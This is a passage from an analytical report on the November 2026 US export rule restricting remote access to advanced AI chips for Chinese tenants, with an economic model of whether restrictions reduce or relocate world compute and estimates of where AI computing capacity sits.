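Data centers that were already serving such tenants above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that already has all the chips it needs might be able to tolerate such restrictions for a time, but one that is still installing chips could lose the supply for all its customers. Because operators must obtain a licence by the deadline, not just apply for one, they depend on BIS to decide quickly.

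According to Morrison Foerster, goods already in transit when the rule took effect can qualify for a separate, conditional 30-day exemption.

### The exception for recommender systems

The remote-access requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, posts or videos to show each user. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says their systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping or video company can therefore rent more than 760 H100s abroad for this purpose without making the site subject to § 744.24.

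The exception could preserve a good deal of legal demand from Chinese internet companies, but it is hard to police because the same H100 can rank videos in the morning and help train a language model in the afternoon. To rely on the exception, an operator has to know what its tenant is computing as well as who the tenant is, and many cloud customers consider their workloads confidential. If a company rents 1,500 H100s and uses 1,000 of them for recommendations, the natural reading is that only the other 500 count toward the threshold, which would keep the company below it. The operator would then also need some way to show that the chips were really divided this way.

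### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between parties within those countries. BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. The requirement applies regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold or the presence of Chinese tenants, so even a Brazilian company that serves only Brazilian hospitals needs a licence.

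Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are excluded, provided that the seller reports the transaction. BIS has posted reporting instructions but warns that they may change. The exclusion does not cover § 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips freely only while it stays below the threshold for tenants from embargoed countries. The table shows how the two requirements combine.

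| Data center and its tenants | Remote-access licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, local tenants only | No | Yes |
| US-owned, in Malaysia, local tenants only | No | No, if the seller reports |
| US-owned, in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | Yes | No, if the seller reports |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | Yes | Yes |
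| Japanese-owned, in Japan, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | Yes | No |

An American company can therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Malaysian, Japanese or German company can. The AI Diffusion Rule also favored American companies, but it did so through quantity limits. If BIS is slow to grant licences, computing power in Malaysia could keep growing while the share that Malaysian companies own shrinks. Local developers that provide only land, buildings and electricity are in a better position because they can lease powered space to American tenants that bring their own chips.

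The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so a developer that moves a project to a neighbouring country may not escape the requirement. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. Individual foreign companies could be added to the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods. These threats give host governments a reason to police data centers themselves. They also make enforcement more difficult diplomatically, because a government could face trade penalties over the conduct of private companies that have broken none of its laws.

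### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removes the worldwide licence requirement and most of the regulations built around it. Morrison Foerster notes that it also removes several licence exceptions and the control on AI model weights. The rule restores the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds the five countries to them. Most buyers in Switzerland or Poland, which are not on these lists, no longer face the threat of a country cap, either in the regulations or in practice.

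Although BIS was repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, the November rule keeps its provision extending US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips to every destination in the world. Without that provision, BIS would have had trouble regulating an H100 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Japan. The worldwide scope of § 744.24 therefore depends partly on it.

The changes for chip factories address a different way around the controls. A factory that makes or packages an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled data center chip unless the factory can show otherwise. BIS has now given factories fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in certain countries that face licence requirements. Without this change, a Chinese-owned design firm in Singapore, for example, might have had its own AI chips made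 in Taiwan instead of buying or renting Nvidia's.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

The rule has also reopened a dispute between lawyers and BIS over whether data centers could legally rent controlled chips to Chinese companies before November 2026, as many did. Wiley Rein argues in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from renting out chips in this way. BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", under which exports of advanced chips "for" companies that meet the headquarters test already needed a licence. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes a series of "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier deployments.

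The operators' case starts with BIS's cloud computing opinions of 2009 and 2014. In its own summary of the rule, BIS describes the restrictions as new, and a 90-day period to license existing services would be odd if those services had always been illegal. Supporters of the rule have used similar language. In a House committee statement, Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praises the closure of "loopholes", a word usually used for things the law allowed. A politician's choice of word carries little legal weight, however.

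BIS can reply that those opinions concerned the service of providing computing power, not the shipment of the chips behind it. If a Chinese company chose the servers, arranged the money and had a newly formed Singaporean firm buy them for the Chinese company's sole use, a seller that knew this would have had trouble claiming that the chips were not for the Chinese company. A general cloud provider that bought chips for many customers, one of them Chinese, is in a much stronger position. The dispute probably has no single answer for all earlier deployments, because the answer depends largely on who the chips were for and what the seller knew.

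Large sums could depend on whether past shipments were legal, because General Prohibition 10 could expose lenders and operators to liability if they know of an illegal one. BIS's May 2026 assurance to existing operators offers them limited protection. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, it protects genuine operators that are "otherwise acting consistently with the EAR", and whether they are doing so is in dispute. BIS clarified in June that the May guidance also covered servers and other products containing the most powerful chips.

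Greenberg Traurig reads BIS's May reference to voluntary disclosure as a possible sign of closer enforcement. Operators with large Chinese tenants therefore face a difficult choice before February. If they apply for a licence to continue, the application would normally describe the existing service, which could give BIS evidence about a period when the legality of that service is contested. If they don't apply, they have to end the service or risk their future supply of chips. Some may drop the tenant even where BIS would have granted the licence.

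### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would take a more direct approach by letting BIS regulate remote access itself. BIS could then control foreign persons' online use of items under its jurisdiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The firm attributes the bill's passage in the House partly to the recent chip controls, which drew attention to what many people saw as a gap in BIS's existing powers.

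Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. In November, BIS still based its control on shipments and transfers of chips, as one would expect of an agency without the authority in the bill.

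The Act would cover some access that the November rule does not. Moving a chip within the United States is not an export, so § 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia. Under the Act, BIS could write rules for that company too. It could also restrict services at overseas data centers that already have the chips they need, without having to treat a new customer as a change in the chips' end use. Because Congress would have granted this power expressly, BIS would depend less on contested readings of its older rules.

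The Act could also allow a narrower control. Under the November rule, BIS can influence a Chinese tenant's access mainly by holding up chip shipments to the whole data center, including chips for other customers. If BIS could license the service directly, it could refuse the Chinese tenant and let the operator's shipments continue. Whether this would be less restrictive overall would depend on the rules BIS wrote, since the Act would apply to far more than AI chips and would not itself set a threshold such as 12 million TPP.

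## Economic reasoning: when a restriction reduces world capacity and when it moves it

BIS can keep chips from reaching a data center, or it can push the operator to turn away certain customers. Either restriction leaves chips, a building, or installed servers unused, at least for a while. If somebody else can use them, computing power moves to another place or another user; otherwise, the world has less of it. A small model with invented numbers is enough to distinguish the two cases.

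### A model with chips and powered space

Suppose that each unit of chips needs one unit of powered space. Then:

Regional capacity = the smaller of the region's chips and its powered space

World capacity = the sum of the regional capacities

In this example, one unit is 10,000 H100s, which need 12 megawatts of IT power at 1.2 kilowatts each. Manufacturers can supply 100 units of chips and will sell them wherever there is powered space. Close US allies such as Japan have 25 units of powered space. Other third countries, such as Malaysia and Brazil, have 30 units of space, which is assumed to fill up first because building there is cheap. The example leaves out China and other embargoed countries because most controlled chips cannot legally go there.

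The US government now caps the other third countries at 10 units of chips, so 20 units of their space can no longer hold controlled chips. What happens to the 20 units of chips that would have gone there depends on how much powered space the United States has.

| US powered space | World powered space | Usable space after the cap | World capacity before | World capacity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
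| 75 | 130 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 115 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| 45 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

If the United States has 75 units of space, it and its allies have 30 units empty before the cap, which is enough for all 20 units of blocked chips. If it has 60 units, only 15 are empty, so 5 units of chips sit idle. If it has 45, none are empty and all 20 units of chips sit idle. In each case, the loss is the space closed off minus the spare space elsewhere, or zero if the spare space is larger.

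At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, twenty idle units, or 240 megawatts, amount to about $6.2 billion of hardware. The empty buildings in third countries would have cost another $2.9 billion, and their owners lose the use of that money in all three cases, even where the world loses no capacity.

Capacity located in the capped countries falls from 30 units to 10 in all three cases, whatever the United States has. The claim that restrictions reduce computing power outside the West is therefore true if it means capacity located there. The United States and its allies gain all 20 of the lost units in one case, 15 in another and none in the third.

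No cap of this kind is in force, but a licence requirement works like one if BIS refuses or delays enough applications.

### Why the scarce input decides

When chips are the scarce input, opening or closing a data hall in Malaysia doesn't change world capacity, because any chips it doesn't use go to a hall somewhere else. When powered space is the scarce input, opening the hall adds as much capacity as it can hold, and closing it removes that capacity.

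In the middle case, with 60 units of US space, chips are scarce before the cap and space is scarce after it. The cap therefore lowers world capacity by 5 units, even though chips were the constraint when it was imposed. A milder cap of 15 would have closed off only as much space as was spare elsewhere, and world capacity would have stayed at 100.

The November 2026 rule also leaves some space in third countries unrestricted, because BIS exempts companies headquartered in the US from the licence requirement for the five named countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 48% of them by investment value, which it used as a stand-in for computing capacity. If the same share held for the 30 units in the model, even refusing every licence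 would close off only 15.6 units. World capacity would then be 99.4 units in the middle case and 84.4 with 45 units of US space.

That share is only a rough guide to the five countries. The sample covers the whole world outside the United States, data collection ended in 2024, and the researchers could identify no operator for 36% of the investment.

### The dispute over what is short

In 2025 Congress debated the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chip sellers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Supporters and opponents had to take a position on whether chips were in short supply, and their answers also apply to restrictions on data centers in countries the bill was not about, such as Malaysia and Brazil.

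Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the GAIN AI Act, argued in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) that chips for China use the same memory, substrates and packaging lines as chips for American customers. It cited analysts who expected packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that since 2022 there have been more willing buyers than Nvidia chips, so any chip sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers. If Allen is right, a chip that BIS keeps out of a third country goes to another buyer.

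An Nvidia spokesperson denied that there was a problem, saying in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) that sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, published by Allen's own institution, CSIS, also contradicts Allen and calls the shortage nonexistent, though it relies partly on Nvidia's statements.

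Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had made that denial harder to believe by telling investors in August 2025 that "Everything's sold out". Transformer reports that Nvidia later qualified this by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. The distinction is fair, whatever Nvidia's motive, because clouds can be fully booked for lack of either chips or powered space. Long waits for delivery are ambiguous too. The policy analyst Paul Triolo thought they might just be the normal lead time for a complicated product.

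ARI replied to Nvidia that if chips really were plentiful, Nvidia could fill every American order and still sell to China, so the bill would cost it nothing. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) disagrees, arguing that foreign buyers would bargain differently if they knew an American company could take the deal at the last minute. But that objection is about prices and doesn't refute ARI's point about quantities.

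If Nvidia's denial is correct and there are enough chips for everyone, something else must be limiting computing power, probably powered space. Closing usable sites in Malaysia would then reduce world capacity. If ARI is right that chips are scarce, the same limits would mostly send chips to other buyers, provided those buyers have powered space for them. ARI's letter doesn't discuss whether they do.

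Brookings concludes that electricity was increasingly the limit on data center capacity in the United States. It quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said of the company's previous few years, "We were short the space or the power." Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that the bottleneck was perhaps power and might at some point move to chips. Both were describing their own companies, and Brookings discloses that both companies are donors. Still, they buy enough chips to know which input they were waiting for, and Jassy's remark suggests that the bottleneck can change within a few years.

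The Institute for Progress (IFP) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by comparing countries. It argued that bottlenecks in memory and packaging affect data centers everywhere, while power was the main technological barrier in the United States. It forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 gigawatts of extra power by 2030, while US generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts. On that trend, most new capacity would have to be built abroad. IFP cited a US-owned developer that was already offering a five-gigawatt campus in Brazil to meet demand that the United States could not.

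Those figures put the United States in the third case, where space in other countries is most valuable. However, IFP used them to argue for building power plants faster at home, and the US forecast now looks low. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports an estimate by RAND, a US research institute, of about 82 gigawatts of net additional US capacity. But more than half of that is generation outside the main grid supply, such as plants at the data centers themselves.

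Critics of chip deals with Gulf states assume, by contrast, that the United States has room for more data centers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, complained in TIME's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports* that the deals sent abroad data centers that companies could build in the United States and chips that could go to American firms. That is correct if the United States has enough electricity to run the chips, but otherwise the chips kept at home would sit unused.

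### How long a loss lasts

Developers can respond to a shortage of powered space by building more of it. In the case with 45 units of US space, suppose the cap leads American and allied developers to add 5 more units a year than they otherwise would have. The loss is then 20 units in the first year, 15 in the second, 10 in the third, 5 in the fourth and zero in the fifth. In total, the world loses 50 unit-years of computing, the same as if all 20 units had stood idle for two and a half years.

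New American data centers offset the capacity lost to the cap only if developers would not have built them anyway. Idle chips give developers a strong reason to build, but they do not get substations built sooner. If American developers were already building as fast as utilities could connect them, the cap would produce no extra space, and the loss would last until powered space caught up with the supply of chips for some other reason.

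It is uncertain how fast the United States could respond. IFP put the delays for new transmission lines and grid connections at ten years, and therefore recommended generating power at the data center itself. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that a combination of reforms could free 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030, but the government may not make these reforms. The largest gains would come from faster grid connection, partly by letting new power plants use spare connection rights at existing sites. TechRepublic reports that most planned additions on the grid side are in Texas, while some other regions may gain little capacity or lose it as old plants close.

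Waiting also uses up a chip's useful life. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) says that AI chips last three to five years before they need replacing. If performance doubles every 1.4 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, new models will be about 1.6 times as fast as a chip that has spent a year in storage. Manufacturers would probably cut production before they stockpiled many such chips, so much of the loss would be chips that were never made.

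The investment condition in the March 2026 draft rule, which BIS withdrew, could have shortened the wait. If a Gulf fund pays for 5 units of new US space, the loss in the third case falls from 20 to 15, but it stays at 20 if an American company would have built the same site with other money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that headline investment promises often include projects already under way.

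### Limits on tenants

The remote-access requirement in the November 2026 rule is aimed at customers. For example, a Malaysian operator might have 10 units of chips running and rent 4 of them to a Chinese AI company. If the operator can't get a licence to continue, it ends the contract. If a Japanese company then takes over the 4 units, Malaysia and the world have the same working capacity as before, but Chinese companies have 4 fewer units to use.

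If no new customer comes, 4 units stand idle. This can happen even when chips are scarce worldwide, because installed servers are harder to redirect to another buyer than new ones. The operator would have to find a buyer, dismantle the equipment and, in Malaysia, probably get a licence to transfer it. If a new tenant moves in after six months, 2 unit-years of capacity are lost.

World capacity does not fall if a limit on sites leaves spare space elsewhere, or if other customers can replace the tenants a restriction excludes. Replacement customers should be easy to find during a shortage of computing power, but perhaps not all at once and in the same place. Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), and Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that Malaysian projects that depend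 on Chinese demand may be at risk.

A limit on tenants becomes a limit on sites when the operator keeps the restricted tenant and BIS refuses to license chips for the whole building. The separate licence requirement for five countries can have the same effect on buildings with no Chinese tenants. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that shipments are temporarily suspended. While the suspension lasts, its effect on world capacity again depends on whether buyers elsewhere have room for the chips.

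Private companies can impose limits on tenants too. Early in November, Nvidia reportedly required foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Suppose a provider earns $100 million a year, $70 million of it from Chinese customers. If it can re-let its servers at the same price, it must replace $21 million of Chinese revenue with revenue from elsewhere. If it can't, it must give up about $41 million, because its total revenue shrinks as Chinese customers leave. Re-letting therefore roughly halves the Chinese revenue it must give up and keeps all its servers in use.

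Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favored a narrower limit that would have stopped Chinese customers from using exported chips remotely for training advanced models or for military and intelligence work. It would have let them keep renting for other purposes, because keeping them dependent on foreign clouds benefits the United States. Such a limit would displace fewer tenants and leave less space to re-let. It would also be harder to check, for the same reason as the exception for recommender systems.

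### Whether a shortage makes enforcement costly

A shortage of chips and a shortage of powered space affect the companies involved differently.

| What happens | Chips scarce, space plentiful | Space scarce, chips plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| A seller refuses an order | Another buyer takes the chips | Other buyers may have no room |
| An owner loses a tenant that rented installed chips | Re-lets quickly | Re-lets quickly |
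| An owner loses a tenant that brought its own chips | Space may stay empty | Re-lets quickly |
| A finished site cannot get chips | World capacity is unchanged | World capacity falls |

In a worldwide shortage of data centers (the right-hand column), keeping chips out of finished sites is costly, as some people argue, because nobody else can run those chips and sellers lose the orders. The same argument is mostly wrong about turning away tenants. An owner with powered space in a tight market has other applicants, so it loses less by obeying the rule than it would in a glut.

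Evasion is a separate matter. A company that cares only about money will break the rules if:

extra profit from evasion > chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a reseller can earn an extra $10 million by passing servers to a prohibited buyer, with a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter the sale. If a shortage doubles the extra profit, BIS has to double either the penalty or the chance of detection.

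But a shortage can also raise the loss. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat of refusing future export licences to be the US government's strongest tool, because operators have to keep replacing their chips. Losing access hurts most when chips are hard to get from anyone else. The threat should therefore deter a large cloud company, since its business depends on continued deliveries, but it will not deter a shell company set up for a single purchase. As a result, a chip shortage probably pushes evasion toward small, disposable firms, which are harder to trace.

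Some evidence suggests that evasion is profitable. Udinmwen cites a $2.8 million markup on chips as the reason buyers take the risk, and ARI's letter cites investigations that found at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled into China within three months of tighter controls in 2025. But neither figure isolates the effect of a shortage. A ban creates a markup by itself, because prohibited buyers will pay more than the market price even when everyone else can get chips easily.

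Much of the everyday burden of enforcement would be the same if data center capacity were plentiful. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia has warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, which gives them a reason to check clients in any market. In *AI Export Controls*, American Action Forum objects that an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act might require US universities to get licences before foreign students could use cloud services. That would burden universities even if there were spare capacity.

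### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that any unit of powered space can replace any other. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that computing cannot move freely, because power, cooling, reliability and latency (the delay in sending data over a distance) all depend on the site. A hall built for older servers may not be able to cool the newest chips. A data center in Texas can train an AI model for a company in Jakarta, but the company's users will get slower responses from it than from one in Johor.

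Spare space is also less useful when it is split into small pieces. IFP notes that chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so a delay in one place holds up all the others. Five spare units spread across ten buildings are therefore a poor replacement for one five-unit site, at least for training the largest AI models. Because of both problems, a limit on sites causes a larger loss than the economic model predicts.

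Assuming a fixed supply of 100 units of chips is reasonable for a year or two if packaging lines are full. Over a longer period, manufacturers that lose customers may build fewer production lines, so supply would shrink or grow more slowly. Developers in third countries may also stop building if they expect refusals. That loss would be hard to see because those data centers would never reach a planning application.

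The example also leaves out Chinese chips. If the capped countries filled their 20 empty units of space with Huawei processors, their own capacity would recover, but world capacity would increase only if China had chips that it lacked the power to run. Brookings expects China to have abundant electricity, and ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* argues that China has an acute chip shortage and cannot produce more, so each chip it sends to the Gulf is one fewer at home. If so, Chinese exports would move computing power out of China without adding to the world total.

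## Measurements: where AI computing capacity is and what is in short supply

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Researchers know much less about which places are short of chips and which are short of data center space with power. The type of shortage largely determines whether a restriction reduces the world's capacity or only moves it.

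### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates the shares from customs records and adds the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful here because most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips ships to buyers from Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that manufacturers package nearly all of these chips there.

The American share is growing. In the first half of 2026 the United States took 78% of new AI computing power, 何 reports, so the share going to everyone else was 22%, compared with an average of 28% since 2022. But a smaller share can still be a larger amount. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If other countries had received 28% of sales a year earlier, their new capacity would have changed as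 follows:

2.5 × 22% ÷ 28% ≈ 2.0

On that assumption, countries outside the United States added about twice as much computing power as a year earlier, even as their share fell. If US restrictions reduce computing power abroad, they do so only in the sense that it would have grown even faster without them. Market shares can't be used to test this, because the American share might have risen anyway. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and they have their own reasons to build in the United States.

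China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. This gap has been attributed to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

An older set of figures comes from Epoch AI's list of known AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work as one system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) repeats the 2025 result that the United States had about three quarters of the listed performance and China about 15%. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used the same list up to July 2025. They treated the Chinese figure as a lower bound because the list included only verified systems and China discloses little, and they left China out of their chart of planned growth to 2030. China's lower share in the customs data doesn't necessarily mean that it lost ground,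 because Epoch AI's list covers large known clusters, while the customs method tries to count every chip.

### How much capacity is outside the West

The data only narrow the share of AI computing power outside the West to between 10% and 28%, if "the West" means the United States, Europe and close allies such as Japan and Australia. China alone has 10%, and 28% is the share held by all countries other than the United States. The true figure must be well below 28%, since Europe and Japan have large data centers.

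The regional distribution looks different when measured by electrical capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate each region's capacity at the end of 2026 by adding up the capacity of individual buildings. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this data and so benefits if customers think it is better than the alternatives. The table compares their figures with Epoch AI's shares of computing power.

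| Region | Data center capacity | Share of capacity | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 gigawatts | 50% | 72% |
| China | 24 gigawatts | 22% | 10% |
| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | 15 gigawatts | 14% | – |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 14 gigawatts | 13% | – |
| Latin America | 2 gigawatts | 2% | – |
| All countries except the United States and China | 31 gigawatts | 28% | 18% |

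The gigawatts in the table cover data centers of every kind, including many that run websites, company databases and other ordinary software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of 20 million H100s. At 1.2 kilowatts each, that many H100s would need about 24 gigawatts of IT power. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so AI probably used less than a quarter of the table's 111 gigawatts at the time of that estimate.

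For each gigawatt of data center capacity, the United States has about three times as much AI computing power as China and a little over twice as much as the other countries combined. AI chips are therefore more concentrated in the United States than data center capacity is. This doesn't show that Malaysia or Germany has room for more AI chips, because ordinary servers may fill their data centers.

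Counts of cloud services show a similar pattern. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (groups of data centers that a cloud company sells as one location) in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 30 of those countries. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. But the count treats a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with a hundred thousand, so the near-even split is weak evidence of how computing power is distributed.

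### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Capacity located in a country may belong to a foreign company, and Richardson and colleagues' review of 775 projects is the best evidence on this. In 2024 they searched for data centers in 193 countries and found projects in 123, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then read the articles it found and recorded the details by hand. Because they asked about "sovereign compute projects", the sample may overrepresent government-backed projects relative to ordinary commercial ones.

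| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The remaining 52% of investment in the first row includes projects whose operator the review did not identify. It identified a non-American operator for only about 16% of all investment. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if US companies run none of the unidentified projects, to 84%, if they run all of them. For AI projects the range is 56% to 81%.

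American companies probably run most of the publicly recorded AI capacity outside the United States. Chinese sites are a large gap in these records because China discloses little about them, and Richardson and colleagues say their figures probably underestimate what Chinese companies operate. The sample also predates most of the recent construction in Southeast Asia. The research firm Structure Research, quoted in the Chinese business magazine 财经 (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*), says contracted capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Contracted capacity includes space that customers have reserved but developers may not have finished building.

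### Chips that are not where the records put them

Sales records can list chips in the wrong country. Customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, according to 财经, but more than 99% of that equipment goes elsewhere. Counting chips by billing address would therefore greatly overstate Singapore's computing power.

Customs records avoid that mistake but can miss chips that are later shipped elsewhere. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some chips that appear to be in Malaysia may therefore be in China. Trade statistics rarely match exactly, and the category includes servers without AI chips, so the gap suggests diversion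 but doesn't show how many chips were diverted.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China, which implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the 20 million worldwide. This is in line with the customs-based share. If everything else stays the same, China's share ranges from about 8% with the low smuggling estimate to about 15% with the high one.

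SemiAnalysis favors a figure toward the upper end. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, equal to about 1.25 million H100s. They also say that Nvidia's suppliers have consistently shipped far more GPUs than known data centers outside China can account for. The gap could reflect diversion, chips in storage or uncounted data centers. The last two would matter for measuring a shortage, since stored chips add nothing to working capacity.

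### How much capacity abroad serves Chinese companies

Nobody outside the industry has a full count of how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers don't publish the figure, if they track it, and that none is known to share it with the US government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government was still mapping Chinese rentals of Nvidia chips abroad in August 2026. BIS restricted those rentals three months later.

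The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. Her base case uses publicly known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% is linked to China.

The gap between the two estimates is the capacity with unknown tenants, about 31% of the total. Another 37% has no known Chinese link and known tenants. If Chinese companies are as common among the unknown tenants as among the known ones, the share is:

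32% ÷ (32% + 37%) ≈ 46%

There is no strong reason to prefer 46% to the numbers on either side of it. Chinese tenants may be more eager than others to stay unnamed, which would raise the share, but many unknown tenants may be small local firms, which would lower it. The calculation also assumes that her two percentages are shares of the same total, though she describes one as a share of live capacity and the other as a share of total capacity.

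Capacity linked to China also doesn't necessarily serve Chinese customers. A building that a Chinese company owns counts toward the 32% even if an American company rents it. The licence requirement for the five countries depends on who owns the chips, and the remote-access requirement depends on who the tenants are, so the figure is about equally inexact as a measure of the capacity each one covers.

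A count by the New York Times gives a similar result. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, reports that at least 29 of 85 large data centers in the same four countries, or 34%, came from companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers. This agreement is some support but not strong confirmation, because the newspaper counted buildings while Garcia Herrero measured capacity, and both may have relied on some of the same industry data.

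Garcia Herrero cites Institute for Progress estimates that capacity rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total computing capacity in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. The 2027 figure is unrelated to the 32% for Southeast Asia. She gives no range for either estimate, but other work offers a rough check.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those they access remotely, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reaches about the same figure by starting from what Chinese AI companies need. This second estimate was made without knowledge of the first, but according to the analysis, it involves a good deal of guessing, and both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

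Subtracting the about 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply are physically in China from the total of 2.8 million leaves 0.8 million abroad, or 29%. That is close to the Institute for Progress's 23%. But the uncertainty in the total is much larger than 0.8 million, so 23% is plausible, but so is a share half or twice as large.

Taking the estimates at face value gives a sense of scale:

2.8 million × 23% ≈ 640,000 H100-equivalents

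640,000 ÷ 20 million ≈ 3% of the world's AI computing power

ChinaTalk's range gives a result of about 2% to 5.5%. The capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is therefore a small share of the world's total, but a large share of China's and an even larger share of some host countries'. Even if all of those chips sat idle after the November 2026 rule, manufacturers would replace the lost computing power in a few weeks or months.

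At 1.2 kilowatts each, 640,000 H100s need about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power. Everlyn and colleagues expect large Chinese internet companies to double the capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies nearly 2 gigawatts in 2026. The higher 2026 figure may include cooling, ordinary servers and halls that the tenants haven't filled yet. But it leaves out hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from Western clouds, so the two estimates agree only on the order of magnitude.

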